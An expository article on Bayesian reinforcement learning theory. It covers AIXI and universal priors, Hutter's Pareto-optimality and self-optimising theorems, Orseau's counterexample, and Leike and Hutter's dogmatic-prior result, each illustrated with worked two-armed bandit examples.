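# Dogmatic priors and the triviality of Pareto optimality for Bayesian reinforcement learners

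## How a Bayesian agent uses its prior to choose actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error how to collect more reward, usually without knowing how their environment works. A Bayesian reinforcement learner starts with a prior, which is a list of possible environments with a probability weight on each. It updates the weights as evidence comes in and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over the environments according to their weights.

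Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, the best-known agent of this kind, in 2000. It came with several proofs of optimality, and for some years this approach looked like a complete theoretical account of how an ideal learner should behave. Then Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of prior makes the agent follow almost any fixed course of behaviour and never explore. They also proved that Pareto optimality, which had been cited in AIXI's favour, holds for every course of behaviour once the list of environments contains all computable ones.

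### Histories, policies and values

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and outgoing data packets, whose observations are camera and sensor readings, and whose reward might come from a human supervisor.

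A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything the agent has done and seen. The true environment is μ. For a history h, ν(h) is the probability that ν assigns to the observations and rewards in h when the agent takes the actions in h.

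Much of the practical literature assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, and often that the agent can reach any situation from any other. The general theory drops both assumptions, so a reward at step 1,000 may depend on an action at step 1, and some mistakes may be permanent.

Rewards added up over an endless future can come to infinity, so the theory gives each step a discount weight γₜ and requires the weights to have a finite sum. Let Γₜ be the total weight from step t onwards. The value of π in ν after history h is then

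V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …]

where E is the expectation when π acts in ν from h onwards. In words, value is the average future reward, with near steps counting for more than distant ones. Dividing by Γₜ keeps it between 0 and 1: a policy that earns 0.3 at every step has value 0.3. The best attainable value in ν is V*(ν | h), and a policy that reaches it after every history is optimal in ν. With finitely many actions, observations and rewards, such a policy always exists.

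The usual choice of weights is geometric, γₜ = γᵗ for a fixed γ below 1. The effective horizon measures how far ahead the agent looks. It is the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε, so everything beyond it carries at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is 44 steps. Two policies that act alike over an effective horizon differ in value by at most ε in any environment, and proofs in this field often use this fact. If γₜ = 1/t² instead, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the weights are zero after some last step m.

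### From a prior to a mixture

The agent does not know μ. It has an environment class, the countable set of environments to which it gives positive weight, and a prior w that fixes those weights. The theory normally assumes that μ is somewhere in the class, which is a mild assumption if the class is large enough. The Bayes mixture ξ is the prior-weighted average of all the environments:

ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h), with the sum running over the class.

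The mixture is itself a rule for the probability of the next observation and reward, so one can treat it as an environment and ask which policy does best in it. That policy is the Bayes-optimal one. Learning needs no extra machinery, because it happens when the agent conditions on its history. After h, the weight on ν becomes the posterior

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h)/ξ(h).

Environments that gave the actual history a high probability gain weight, and the others lose it. A deterministic environment's weight falls to zero at its first wrong prediction, while a noisy environment's weight only shrinks. If two environments assign the same probability to everything the agent has seen, the ratio of their weights stays exactly what it was in the prior, however long the history.

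The value of a policy in the mixture is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the single environments:

V(π, ξ | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν | h).

To see why, take any continuation x of the history. Its probability under ξ is ξ(hx)/ξ(h), which is the sum of w(ν) · ν(hx)/ξ(h). Multiply and divide each term by ν(h), and the term becomes w(ν | h) times the probability of x under ν. So the mixture's forecast is the weighted average of the separate forecasts, and since an expectation is linear in the probabilities, the same holds for expected reward. (An environment with ν(h) = 0 has no posterior weight and drops out of the sum.)

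### When to try the unknown arm

A problem with two slot machines, called a two-armed bandit, illustrates this. Arm A gives a reward of 0.3 at every step, and the agent knows this. Arm B also gives a constant reward, but the agent doesn't know whether it is 0.9 or 0. The class therefore contains two environments, a good one and a bad one. The agent's prior assigns weight p to the good one, and the discount is geometric.

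Only two plans are worth comparing. The agent can pull A forever, which has value 0.3 in both environments. Or it can pull B once, stay if B pays 0.9, and go back to A if B pays nothing. In the good environment the second plan has value 0.9. In the bad one the first step carries a share 1 − γ of the total weight and earns nothing, while the rest earns 0.3, so the value is 0.3γ. Averaging by the prior gives

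0.9p + 0.3γ(1 − p),

which exceeds 0.3 exactly when p > (1 − γ)/(3 − γ).

In a simple example, action A always gives reward 0.3, and action B always gives either 0.9, with prior probability p, or 0. Trying B once reveals which, and the agent then keeps to the better action. With discounted sums scaled by 1 − γ, staying with A is worth 0.3. If γ = 0.9 and p = 10%, trying B is worth 0.09 + 0.243 = 0.333, so the agent tries it at once. If p is 2% instead, trying B is worth about 0.283, and the agent stays with A. It also stays with A if p is 10% but γ is 0.5, because trying B is then worth 0.225. An agent that cared only about the next reward would try B only if p were above one third.

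| Discount γ | Effective horizon (ε = 0.01) | Prior weight above which the agent tries arm B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 steps | 20% |
| 0.9 | 44 steps | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 459 steps | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 4,603 steps | 0.05% |

A more patient agent will try B even when it thinks B is less likely to be good, because it gives more weight to the rewards that follow a good discovery and less to the reward lost on one wasted pull. Below the threshold, the agent never tries B. Arm A gives a reward of 0.3 in both environments, so both assign probability 1 to the rewards the agent observes, and its posterior stays at p. Under geometric discounting, it therefore faces the same decision at every step and keeps choosing A.

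The shape of the discount matters here as well as its size. With weights 1/t², the agent becomes more far-sighted over time. At p = 2%, it pulls A 47 times and learns nothing from them, then tries B at step 48 only because its horizon has lengthened.

Bayesian agents do explore when their prior makes exploring seem worthwhile, as Leike points out. The agent with p = 10% and γ = 0.9 tries B even though it expects B to be the worse arm with probability 90%. If it knew the truth about B in advance, it could expect 0.36 (0.9 with probability 10%, 0.3 otherwise). Without that knowledge it expects 0.333, and the difference of 0.027 is the expected loss from a wasted pull. The calculation is harder for noisier bandits, but John Gittins showed in 1979 that one can still find the Bayes-optimal policy by computing a single number for each arm separately.

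### The universal prior and AIXI

In the two-arm problem, someone simply picks a value for p. A general learner needs a prior over every environment it might meet, and a reason for the weight on each one.

Ray Solomonoff proposed one in the 1960s, for the problem of predicting sequences. Start with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate every other computer when it has the right program. Fix one such machine as the reference machine. The complexity K(ν) of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on that machine, and its prior weight is

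w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), up to normalisation.

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. This is like generating a program for a machine by flipping coins, where a given program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Simpler environments get more weight, in line with Occam's razor, and every computable environment gets some. Any prior that gives positive weight to every environment in the class counts as a universal prior, so many different priors qualify.

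Strictly, the class contains the lower semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, possibly without any bound on the remaining error. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and one can read the shortfall as the chance that the environment ends. The looser class is useful in proofs. Leike and Hutter note that if the universal prior is lower semicomputable, the mixture ξ belongs to the class, so one can use it to build further environments.

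AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for a universal prior. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presented it as an extension of Solomonoff's theory of prediction to agents that act. No program can compute AIXI, so it serves as an ideal against which to compare real designs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes it as a theoretical gold standard for single-agent learning because its environment class is so general. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) likewise defines it as the optimal policy in the mixture ξ.

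Strictly there are many AIXIs, at least one for each reference machine. Hutter thought the dependence slight.

### Why prediction forgives a bad prior

In prediction, the prior weight of the true environment limits how many errors a Bayesian predictor can make. Suppose a computable process μ generates a fixed sequence of symbols, and the predictor always picks the most probable next symbol under the mixture ξ. Whenever it is wrong, the correct symbol had probability at most 1/2, so the probability that ξ assigns to the true sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below the prior weight w(μ), because μ alone contributes that much to the mixture. The predictor therefore makes at most log₂(1/w(μ)) errors. If w(μ) is one in a million, it makes at most 19 errors, however long the sequence is.

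With the universal prior the bound is essentially K(μ), and here the choice of machine comes in. To run programs written for one universal machine on another, it is enough to put a fixed translation program in front of them. If the translator is c bits long, no description grows by more than c bits. This is the invariance theorem: changing the reference machine changes complexities by at most a constant that does not depend on the thing described. The bound on prediction errors moves by at most the same constant. (The constant can be enormous, as Leike warns, so the theorem promises nothing about the first thousand or million predictions. It does promise that the errors stop.)

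When a sequence is random, even a predictor that uses the true distribution μ makes mistakes. Hutter shows that if this predictor has expected loss L over n steps, the universal predictor's expected loss is higher by at most 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L · ln 2 · K(μ)). The excess per step shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

All of this depends on the data arriving regardless of what the predictor believes. Suppose an observer forecasts arm B's payments while someone else pulls the lever, and the observer's prior on the good environment is 2%. If B pays 0.9, this poor prior makes the observer wrongly forecast 0 the first time, but every later forecast is right.

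If the observer chooses which lever to pull, with the same prior and γ = 0.9, it pulls A forever. Only a first payment from B would correct its belief about B, but because of that belief it never pulls B. It also sees no sign of a mistake, since it expects 0.3 per step and receives 0.3 per step. Leike proves that this happens in general. For any policy π and any true environment μ in the class, the difference between V(π, ξ | h) and V(π, μ | h) goes to zero with probability 1 as the history h grows. This convergence is on-policy, meaning that it concerns only the histories that the agent's own actions produce. The agent therefore learns the value of its own policy but may stay wrong indefinitely about policies it does not follow.

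Hutter called an environment passive when the agent's output does not influence the sequence, as in prediction. He stated that no bound like the one for prediction can hold for agents that act.

Suppose the two-arm agent starts with p = 10% and γ = 0.9, so it tries B immediately. If we switch to a reference machine on which the good environment takes five more bits to describe and the bad one takes no more, the odds on the good environment drop from 1 to 9 to 1 to 288. The predictor makes at most five more errors as a result, but the agent is now far below its 4.8% threshold and never tries B. If B does yield 0.9, the agent forgoes 0.6 at every step for as long as it runs. A translation constant does not prevent this loss, and no invariance theorem for AIXI is known.

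## 2000 to 2013: the claims that AIXI is optimal, and the first counterexample

An agent that acts cannot have the kind of error bound that makes prediction safe, so Hutter looked for other reasons to recommend AIXI. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), he asked whether any other policy does uniformly better than the Bayes-optimal one, and how close the Bayes-optimal policy comes to the best attainable value in the true environment. He gave encouraging answers to both questions, with proofs that cover countable environment classes in general, including AIXI's.

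### Pareto optimality

Economists call a division of goods Pareto optimal when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Hutter applied the idea to policies, with environments in place of people. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one.

Take the two-arm problem again, with arm A paying 0.3 and a discount of γ = 0.9. Three simple policies have these values:

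| Policy | Value if B pays 0.9 | Value if B pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Try B once, then keep the better arm | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Always pull B | 0.9 | 0 |

Always pulling B is not Pareto optimal, because trying B once does just as well if B is good and better if B is bad. Always pulling A is Pareto optimal, because it earns the maximum in the bad environment, and any policy that matches it there never pulls B and so also earns 0.3 in the good environment. Trying B once is Pareto optimal too, because only policies that start with B reach 0.9 in the good environment, and none of those can earn more than 0.27 in the bad one.

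Hutter's proof that every Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal takes a few lines. Let π be Bayes-optimal, and suppose that some other policy π′ does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Multiply the values in each environment by its prior weight and add them up. No term is lower for π′ than for π, one term is higher, and every weight is positive, so

V(π′, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π′, ν) > Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ).

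But π has the highest value in ξ by definition, so no such π′ exists. Hutter proved the same for the discounted value after any history, so the result also covers an agent that has already interacted with its environment.

The proof assumes only that the prior's weights are positive. Two people who disagree about the reference machine, and therefore about the probability of nearly everything, can both use the proof with their own weights. The result therefore seemed to support Bayesian agents regardless of their prior. But it supports the agent with p = 2%, which never tries B, just as strongly as the agent with p = 10%, which tries B at once. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003), Hutter proved Pareto optimality for Bayesian predictors, noted that this left the choice of weights open, and gave a separate argument from Occam's razor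 for the weights 2^(−K(ν)).

He also regarded Pareto optimality as only a necessary condition, because a policy can be Pareto optimal even if another policy does much better in many environments and only slightly worse in one. He therefore added a stronger standard, balanced Pareto optimality, which a policy meets when no other policy has a higher prior-weighted sum of values over the class. The Bayes-optimal policy meets this standard by definition, since the sum is a policy's value in the mixture, which the Bayes-optimal policy maximizes.

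Balanced Pareto optimality limits how much a rival policy can gain. If the rival's only loss is an amount δ in environment ν₁, its gain in another environment ν₂ is at most δ · w(ν₁)/w(ν₂). With the universal prior, the ratio of weights is 2 to the power K(ν₂) − K(ν₁). A rival that loses 0.0005 in one environment could gain up to 0.512 in another whose shortest description is ten bits longer. The limit loosens exponentially as ν₂ becomes more complex relative to ν₁.

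This stronger standard does depend on the prior, because it weights an agent's performance in each environment by that agent's own prior. Compared with always pulling A, trying B once gains 0.6 if B is good and loses 0.03 if B is bad. When p is 2%, the weighted gain is 0.012 and the weighted loss is 0.0294, so always pulling A is balanced Pareto optimal. When p is 10%, the weighted gain is 0.06 and the weighted loss is 0.027, so trying B is better.

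### The self-optimising theorem

Neither kind of Pareto optimality specifies how much reward the agent collects in the true environment. To address this, Hutter turned to self-optimising policies. Suppose an agent lives for m steps and weights them equally, so its value is its average reward per step. A family of policies, one for each lifetime m, is self-optimising if its value approaches the best attainable value in every environment of the class as m grows. Hutter proved that if a class has any self-optimising policies, the Bayes-optimal policies for that class are also self-optimising.

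The proof rests on a comparison of shortfalls. Call the Bayes-optimal policy π_ξ, and let π be any other policy. Then

w(μ) · [V*(μ) − V(π_ξ, μ)] ≤ Σ w(ν) · [V*(ν) − V(π_ξ, ν)] ≤ Σ w(ν) · [V*(ν) − V(π, ν)].

The first inequality holds because no policy beats the best attainable value, so no shortfall is negative and the sum is at least as large as its term for μ. The second holds because π_ξ has the highest weighted sum of values. So the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in the true environment is at most the average shortfall of π, divided by w(μ). If π falls short by one part in a million on average and w(μ) is one in a thousand, the Bayes-optimal policy falls short by at most one part in a thousand. As in prediction, a poor prior only increases the bound by a constant factor, so the bound still goes to zero if the shortfalls of π go to zero as m grows.

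Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the latest observation and action. It is ergodic, in his sense, if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. This excludes traps, which an agent could never leave. A self-optimising policy for these environments acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps, estimates from them how the environment works, and then follows the best policy for that estimate. With a lifetime of a million steps, it takes 10,000 random actions, or 1% of the total. The error in its estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of random steps, so it is also of the order of 1%, up to constants that depend on the environment. Both the fraction of random steps and the error shrink like m^(−1/3). By the theorem, a Bayes-optimal policy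 does as well in the limit, although it is not instructed to act at random.

A fixed lifetime m is awkward because the agent needs a different policy for each m. Hutter therefore also proved a version for discounted value, in which one policy runs forever and is judged by how well it does from step t onwards, as t grows. In this version, it matters which policy chose the actions before step t.

In Leike's statement of the theorem, some policy π acts in the true environment μ and generates the history h. The condition is that there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … such that, for every environment ν in the class, the value of πₜ in ν after t steps of this history approaches V*(ν | h). If this holds, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ also approaches V*(μ | h) along the histories that π generates. If π is a policy that keeps exploring, the theorem describes a Bayesian agent that takes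 over from π and benefits from what it found. The theorem describes a Bayesian agent that has always made its own decisions only if π is the Bayes-optimal policy. Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion", because Hutter's later book was not explicit on this point. Hutter's 2002 paper did warn that the Bayes-optimal policy's own histories are hard to characterise, so one usually has to prove the condition for all possible sequences of past actions.

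The theorem does not apply to the two-arm agent with p = 2% and γ = 0.9, which only ever pulls A. After such a history, no single policy is close to the best in both environments, because a policy that never tries B falls short by 0.6 if B is good, and one that tries B now falls short by 0.03 if B is bad. The 0.03 does not shrink as the history gets longer, so the condition fails on the agent's own histories. If somebody else had pulled B once at the start, the agent would know which arm was better and would act optimally from then on.

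With the weights 1/t², a single step's share of the remaining total weight falls roughly like 1/t. The relative loss from one wasted pull therefore goes to zero, and the policy "try B once, then keep the better arm" comes arbitrarily close to the best value in both environments after any history. The condition holds, so the Bayes-optimal agent must eventually get close to the best value too, which is why it tries B at step 48. Hutter's result for ergodic processes in the discounted case needs the same assumption that the horizon keeps growing, and geometric discounting does not satisfy it.

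### Why the theorem stops short of all computable environments

The fixed-lifetime version of the theorem does not apply to AIXI's own class, because that class contains environments with traps. In one such environment, taking action α first leads to heaven, which is reward 1 forever, and taking action β first leads to hell, which is reward 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions have each other's effects. Both are easy to program, so both are in AIXI's class. An agent that takes α with probability q falls short of the optimal value by 1 − q in the first environment and by q in the second, so its two shortfalls always add up to 1. No policy is therefore self-optimising in a class that contains both environments, and the theorem requires that one exist.

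Hutter did not think that this counted against the Bayesian agent. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he argued for proving relative results, which show that if some policy has a desirable property in a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy has it too. If no policy can solve a task, he wrote, the Bayesian agent "should not be blamed for failing". His list of open problems on optimality begins with the question "What is meant by universal optimality?", followed by several candidate definitions, some stronger than necessary and others weaker than desirable. He thought it plausible that AIXI has most or all of the properties that an intelligent rational agent should have. He wrote of the claim that AIXI is essentially unique, and so independent of the choice of reference machine, "I expect this to be true, but it has not been proven yet."

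The discounted version left some room for hope. It measures the shortfall from the present history onwards, so an agent that has already fallen into hell has a shortfall of zero, since nothing it could do now would help. Traps alone therefore don't rule out a policy that always ends up doing as well as it still can. A policy is asymptotically optimal when its value approaches the best attainable value in every environment of the class as time goes on, and one could ask whether AIXI has this property. (The definition comes in several strengths, depending on the kind of convergence.)

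### Learning the value of one's own actions

One guarantee that does hold in the class of all computable environments is that the agent's value forecasts converge on-policy. Hutter proved this for averages over possible histories in his 2005 book, and Leike strengthened the result to convergence with probability 1.

The mixture ξ contains the true environment μ with weight w(μ). For a fixed policy, any event in the agent's life that has positive probability under μ therefore also has positive probability under ξ, at least w(μ) times as much. By a theorem on the merging of beliefs, as the history grows, the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ assign to any event in the rest of the agent's life goes to zero with probability 1. Value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the values under ξ and μ cannot differ by more than this largest difference in probability.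 Therefore V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) also goes to zero.

This argument covers only the histories that one policy produces. It leaves out actions the agent doesn't take, so the agent can make perfect forecasts and still choose poorly.

### Rothschild's seller

Economists had met this problem long before AIXI. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and learns about demand at a price only by charging it. Each price is therefore like an arm of a slot machine, and *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* credits Rothschild with showing that a monopolist's pricing problem is often analogous to a two-armed bandit. Rothschild asked whether a seller who prices optimally will eventually learn the truth about demand. With finitely many prices to choose from, the seller is not guaranteed to learn it and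 may settle permanently on a price that is not the best. Other economists later extended the result to more general sets of prices.

In the earlier two-arm problem, the agent lost reward because it never tried the better arm. A seller like Rothschild's can try the better price and reasonably give up on it after bad luck. Suppose the old price brings a guaranteed profit of 0.5 per period. At a new price, the profit is 1 if the customer buys and 0 otherwise, and the chance of a sale is either 80% or 20%. The seller considers these two chances equally likely and discounts with γ = 0.9. Each sale multiplies the odds that the chance is 80% by four, and each failed sale divides them by four.

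The Bayes-optimal plan is to charge the new price until failures outnumber sales by two, then return to the old one. After one net failure, the probability of the good case is 20%. The next attempt at the new price then has an expected profit of only 0.32, but the chance of learning something useful makes it slightly better than going back. After two net failures, the probability is about 6%, and another attempt is no longer worthwhile. From then on the seller charges the old price and gets no more evidence about the new one, so the probability stays at about 6%.

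If the new price is the good one, the seller still reaches two net failures at some point with probability (0.2/0.8)² = 1/16, or about 6%. In those cases, a seller who reasons correctly throughout earns 0.3 less per period forever. A more patient seller would try the new price for longer and abandon it less often. This does not contradict Hutter's theorem, which requires the horizon to grow without limit. A bandit is an ergodic Markov decision process with a single state, and with weights like 1/t² the seller would eventually return to the new price.

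That leaves two possible remedies, a longer horizon and a better prior. A universal prior gives weight to every computable environment, so one might expect it to make an agent explore enough.

### Orseau's counterexample

Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI is suboptimal in some environments, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any static prior. A static prior is fixed by the designer at the start and changes only as the agent conditions on its history. Every agent described so far works this way. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (Orseau, 2013) proves a further theorem. As Leike states it, no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. For each such policy there is an environment in which,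 with probability 1, the policy's value is exactly 1/2 below the best attainable value at every step from some step onwards.

The proof in Leike uses only the rewards 0, 1/2 and 1. It begins with an environment μ in which exploring is useless. The agent has two actions, "stay" and "explore". Staying gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent where it is. Exploring at step t starts a detour that gives a reward of 0 at every step and then returns the agent to where it was. The detour is as long as the agent's effective horizon for ε = 1/t. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, that means 44 steps for a detour starting at step 100, 66 steps at step 1,000 and 88 steps at step 10,000. The best policy in μ is to stay forever, which has a value of 1/2.

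Suppose that a Bayes-optimal agent in μ explores infinitely often. Each time it starts exploring, say at step t, it will receive no reward over a period that carries all but a fraction 1/t of its remaining discount weight. Its true value at step t is therefore at most 1/t. By on-policy convergence, the agent's own forecast of its value must approach its true value, so its forecasts at the steps where it starts exploring must also approach zero.

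But the forecast can't fall that far. The environment μ is deterministic and consistent with everything observed so far, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ). Staying forever earns 1/2 in μ and at least 0 in every other environment, so its value in the mixture is always at least w(μ)/2. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value in the mixture, so its value is also at least w(μ)/2. If w(μ) is one in a thousand, the agent's forecast never drops below 0.0005. From step 2,001 onwards, exploring in μ has a true value below 0.0005, so the agent can explore only while it overestimates the reward to come. On-policy convergence rules out such overestimates from some step onwards, so the agent must eventually stop exploring.

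Let T be a step after the agent has returned from its last detour. Let μ′ be an environment that is identical to μ before step T, but in which exploring pays 1 at every step from T onwards. μ′ is computable, since a program for it needs only the program for μ and the number T. Until step T, the agent sees what it would have seen in μ, so at T it stays, as it would have in μ, and receives 1/2. The same happens at every later step. From T onwards its value is therefore 1/2, while the best attainable value is 1.

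Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. The agent decides that its present course is good enough and that it would lose more by exploring further than it would gain, so it never learns that the environment has changed. Its forecasts remain accurate throughout, because it expects about 1/2 and receives 1/2. The proof uses Hutter's guarantee about what the agent learns to show that these accurate forecasts stop it from exploring and that it therefore acts badly.

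The agent has not excluded μ′ either, since the class contains μ′ and the prior gives it positive weight. μ′ also predicts every observation that the agent ever makes, so the odds between μ′ and μ never move from their prior value. But a change could come at any step, and the prior has to spread its weight over all of those possibilities. Suppose a change at step k has prior odds of 1 to k(k + 1) against no change. If the agent last explored at step s and found nothing, the combined odds on any later change are 1 to s + 1, which is 1 to 1,000 when s = 999. Another prior would give different odds, but the weights of infinitely many possible changes can't add up to more than 1, so the total weight on changes after step s must approach zero as s grows.

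### Every prior fails, each in its own environment

Orseau's argument depends on the prior in only two ways. The prior must give μ positive weight, as every prior over the class does, and it affects the step T by which the agent has stopped exploring. The conclusion holds even if the prior uses a natural reference machine or gives generous weight to changing environments. Giving more weight to late changes may make the agent explore for longer, but the agent still stops, and there is another computable environment that changes after that.

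The environment depends on the prior, however, so Orseau did not find a single computable environment in which all Bayesian agents fail. If a designer knew that the change would come at step 5,000, they could make the agent check by giving that possibility enough weight in the prior. But no designer can choose one prior in advance that works for every possible time of the change.

The generality of the result depends on the detour growing with the horizon. If exploring took a fixed number of steps, an agent with weights like 1/t² would come to treat the lost reward as negligible and could go on exploring, as it does in the two-arm problem. Because the detour grows, a more far-sighted agent gives up reward for correspondingly longer. The detour also defeats priors designed to make the agent explore, such as a strong belief that hell awaits anyone who stops taking detours. An agent that takes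 a detour expects almost no reward over its whole horizon, so after enough of them it has almost nothing left to lose by stopping.

A defender of Bayesian agents could correctly reply that the agent is right to stop, because accepting a whole horizon of zeros to check on a one-in-a-thousand chance would lower its expected reward by its own best estimate. Orseau's theorem doesn't show that the agent fails to maximise expected reward under its prior. But the defender then has to give up the larger claim that such an agent will end up acting well in any computable environment it meets.

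Hutter's defence that an agent should not be blamed for tasks that no policy can solve does not apply here, because μ′ has no trap. The agent could explore at any step after T and collect the full reward of 1 from then on. Leike also describes agents that achieve asymptotic optimality in computable environments by exploring more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. So some policies have a desirable property that the Bayes-optimal policy lacks, which Hutter's relative results were supposed to rule out. The self-optimising theorem still holds. If one of those agents generates the history, a Bayesian agent that evaluates its options along that history will judge them well enough to act optimally. But the Bayesian agent stops collecting the evidence it would need when it generates the history itself.

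## 2015: a prior that makes the agent follow any chosen policy

Orseau's agents explore for a while before they stop, and a different prior may keep them exploring for longer. Leike and Hutter asked how badly an agent can behave with an unlucky or adversarial prior. They found that a prior can make the agent follow almost any policy from the first step, for as long as that policy is expected to bring a little reward. This prior is still universal, so the agent that uses it is an AIXI.

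A prior can make the agent follow any chosen policy by putting most of its weight on environments that send the agent to hell if it ever deviates. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. The example of an ideology in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2015) is a program that does nothing in an endless loop.

### What the theorem guarantees

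Take any computable policy π that never randomises, any Bayes mixture ξ over AIXI's environment class, and any ε > 0. Then there is another mixture ξ′ over the same class with the following property. After every history h in which the agent has acted as π prescribes, and for which

V(π, ξ | h) > ε,

the next action of π is the only optimal action in ξ′.

The condition requires the expected future reward from following π, computed under the original mixture ξ, to exceed ε. Since ε can be one in a million and the condition doesn't compare π with other policies, the theorem can apply even if π would earn 0.01 where another policy would earn 0.99. π's action is the only optimal one under the dogmatic prior, so it doesn't matter how the agent breaks ties. The theorem does not cover an agent that has already departed from π, or one whose expected future reward under π is ε or less.

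### Twins that turn into hell

Leike's 2016 version of the proof is the easiest to follow. It gives each environment ν a twin ν′, whose program runs ν and π side by side. As long as the agent's actions match those of π, the twin passes on ν's observations and rewards. At the first mismatch it switches to hell, where the observation is always the same and the reward is 0 at that step and every later one. The policy π must be computable so that the twin's program can work out what π would have done. Because π is computable, every environment in the class has its twin in the class too.

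Next, shift the weights. Each environment keeps a fraction ε of its prior weight and passes the rest to its twin. Write ρ for the mixture of the twins, so that ρ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν′(h). The new mixture is then

ξ′(h) = ε · ξ(h) + (1 − ε) · ρ(h).

The total weight stays the same, and every environment keeps at least ε times its old weight. The change is harmless for pure prediction, where setting ε = 0.1 raises the bound on a predictor's errors by only log₂ 10, or about 3.3.

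Suppose the agent has followed π up to now. Each environment and its twin have assigned the same probability to everything that happened, so ξ(h) = ρ(h), and ξ′(h) equals both. The posterior weight of the twins, taken together, is

(1 − ε) · ρ(h)/ξ′(h) = 1 − ε,

exactly what it was at the start. The agent still learns which environments fit its experience. But whatever favours an environment favours its twin just as much, so the evidence never separates the two. A million steps without hell do not count against the twins, because the twins also predict a million steps without hell for an agent that conforms.

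It remains to compare the values of conforming and departing. An environment and its twin give π the same value, so

V(π, ξ′ | h) = ε · V(π, ξ | h) + (1 − ε) · V(π, ξ | h) = V(π, ξ | h) > ε.

If the agent takes any other action, the twins contribute nothing to its value from then on. The original environments contribute at most the maximum value of 1, with weight ε. Departing is therefore worth at most

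ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε,

however cleverly the agent continues afterwards. Conforming is worth more than ε, so it is the only optimal choice.

The original 2015 proof used one hostile environment instead of a family of twins. That environment mimics the entire mixture ξ until the agent departs from π, and then turns into hell. Leike and Hutter gave it a weight of 1/2 and gave ξ a weight of ε/2. These weights sum to less than 1, which a universal prior allows. After normalisation, the hostile environment has weight 1/(1 + ε) for as long as the agent follows π, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is slightly less than ε. This proof is shorter than the one with twins, but it requires the class to contain the mixture ξ, which the proof with twins does not.

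### A sure gain the agent refuses

The two-arm problem shows how strong the effect is. Suppose this time that the original prior assigns probability 1 to A always giving a reward of 0.3 and B always giving 0.9. An agent with that prior pulls B at once. Now let the dogma be "always pull A", and set ε = 0.1. The twin, which has 90% of the weight, also gives 0.3 for A, but the first pull of B leads to hell.

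Staying with A yields a reward of 0.3 in both environments. Switching to B yields 0.9 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.09. So the agent stays with A. A's rewards never change the probabilities it assigns to the two environments, so it makes the same choice at every later step. If B would in fact yield 0.9, the agent loses 0.6 per step forever.

The agent would switch if 0.9ε exceeded 0.3, that is, if ε were above 1/3. The theorem guarantees conformity only for ε below 0.3, because its proof allows for an alternative that might yield the maximum of 1. In the 2015 version, where the original mixture has weight ε/(1 + ε), the agent would switch only for ε above 1/2.

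Patience doesn't help the agent here. In the earlier problem, a patient agent would try B even at very long odds, because a bad arm wasted only one pull. Here the agent can't leave hell, so the discount cancels out of the calculation. An agent with γ = 0.999 needs the same odds of one in three as an agent with γ = 0.5. For the same reason, the weights 1/t², which eventually led the earlier agent to try B, don't change this agent's choice.

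### What a single departure does

The dogma has a hold on the agent only until the first departure. Suppose a technician pulls arm B once while the agent is running. B pays 0.9, and the twin had ruled that out, so the twin's posterior weight falls to zero. The same happens in the general case. Once a departure has gone unpunished, ρ(h) = 0, and the posterior weight of an original environment ν is

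ε · w(ν) · ν(h)/(ε · ξ(h)) = w(ν) · ν(h)/ξ(h) = w(ν | h).

The factor ε cancels, so from then on the agent has exactly the beliefs it would have had under the unmodified prior.

The agent's behaviour changes even sooner than its beliefs. After a departure, every twin gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does next, so the twins no longer favour one action over another. The agent therefore acts as it would under the original prior, even if it is nearly certain that it is in hell. Suppose that arm B gives a reward only most of the time, and that it happens to give none on the technician's pull. The agent becomes more confident that hell has begun, but it still acts as an agent with the original prior would after the same history.

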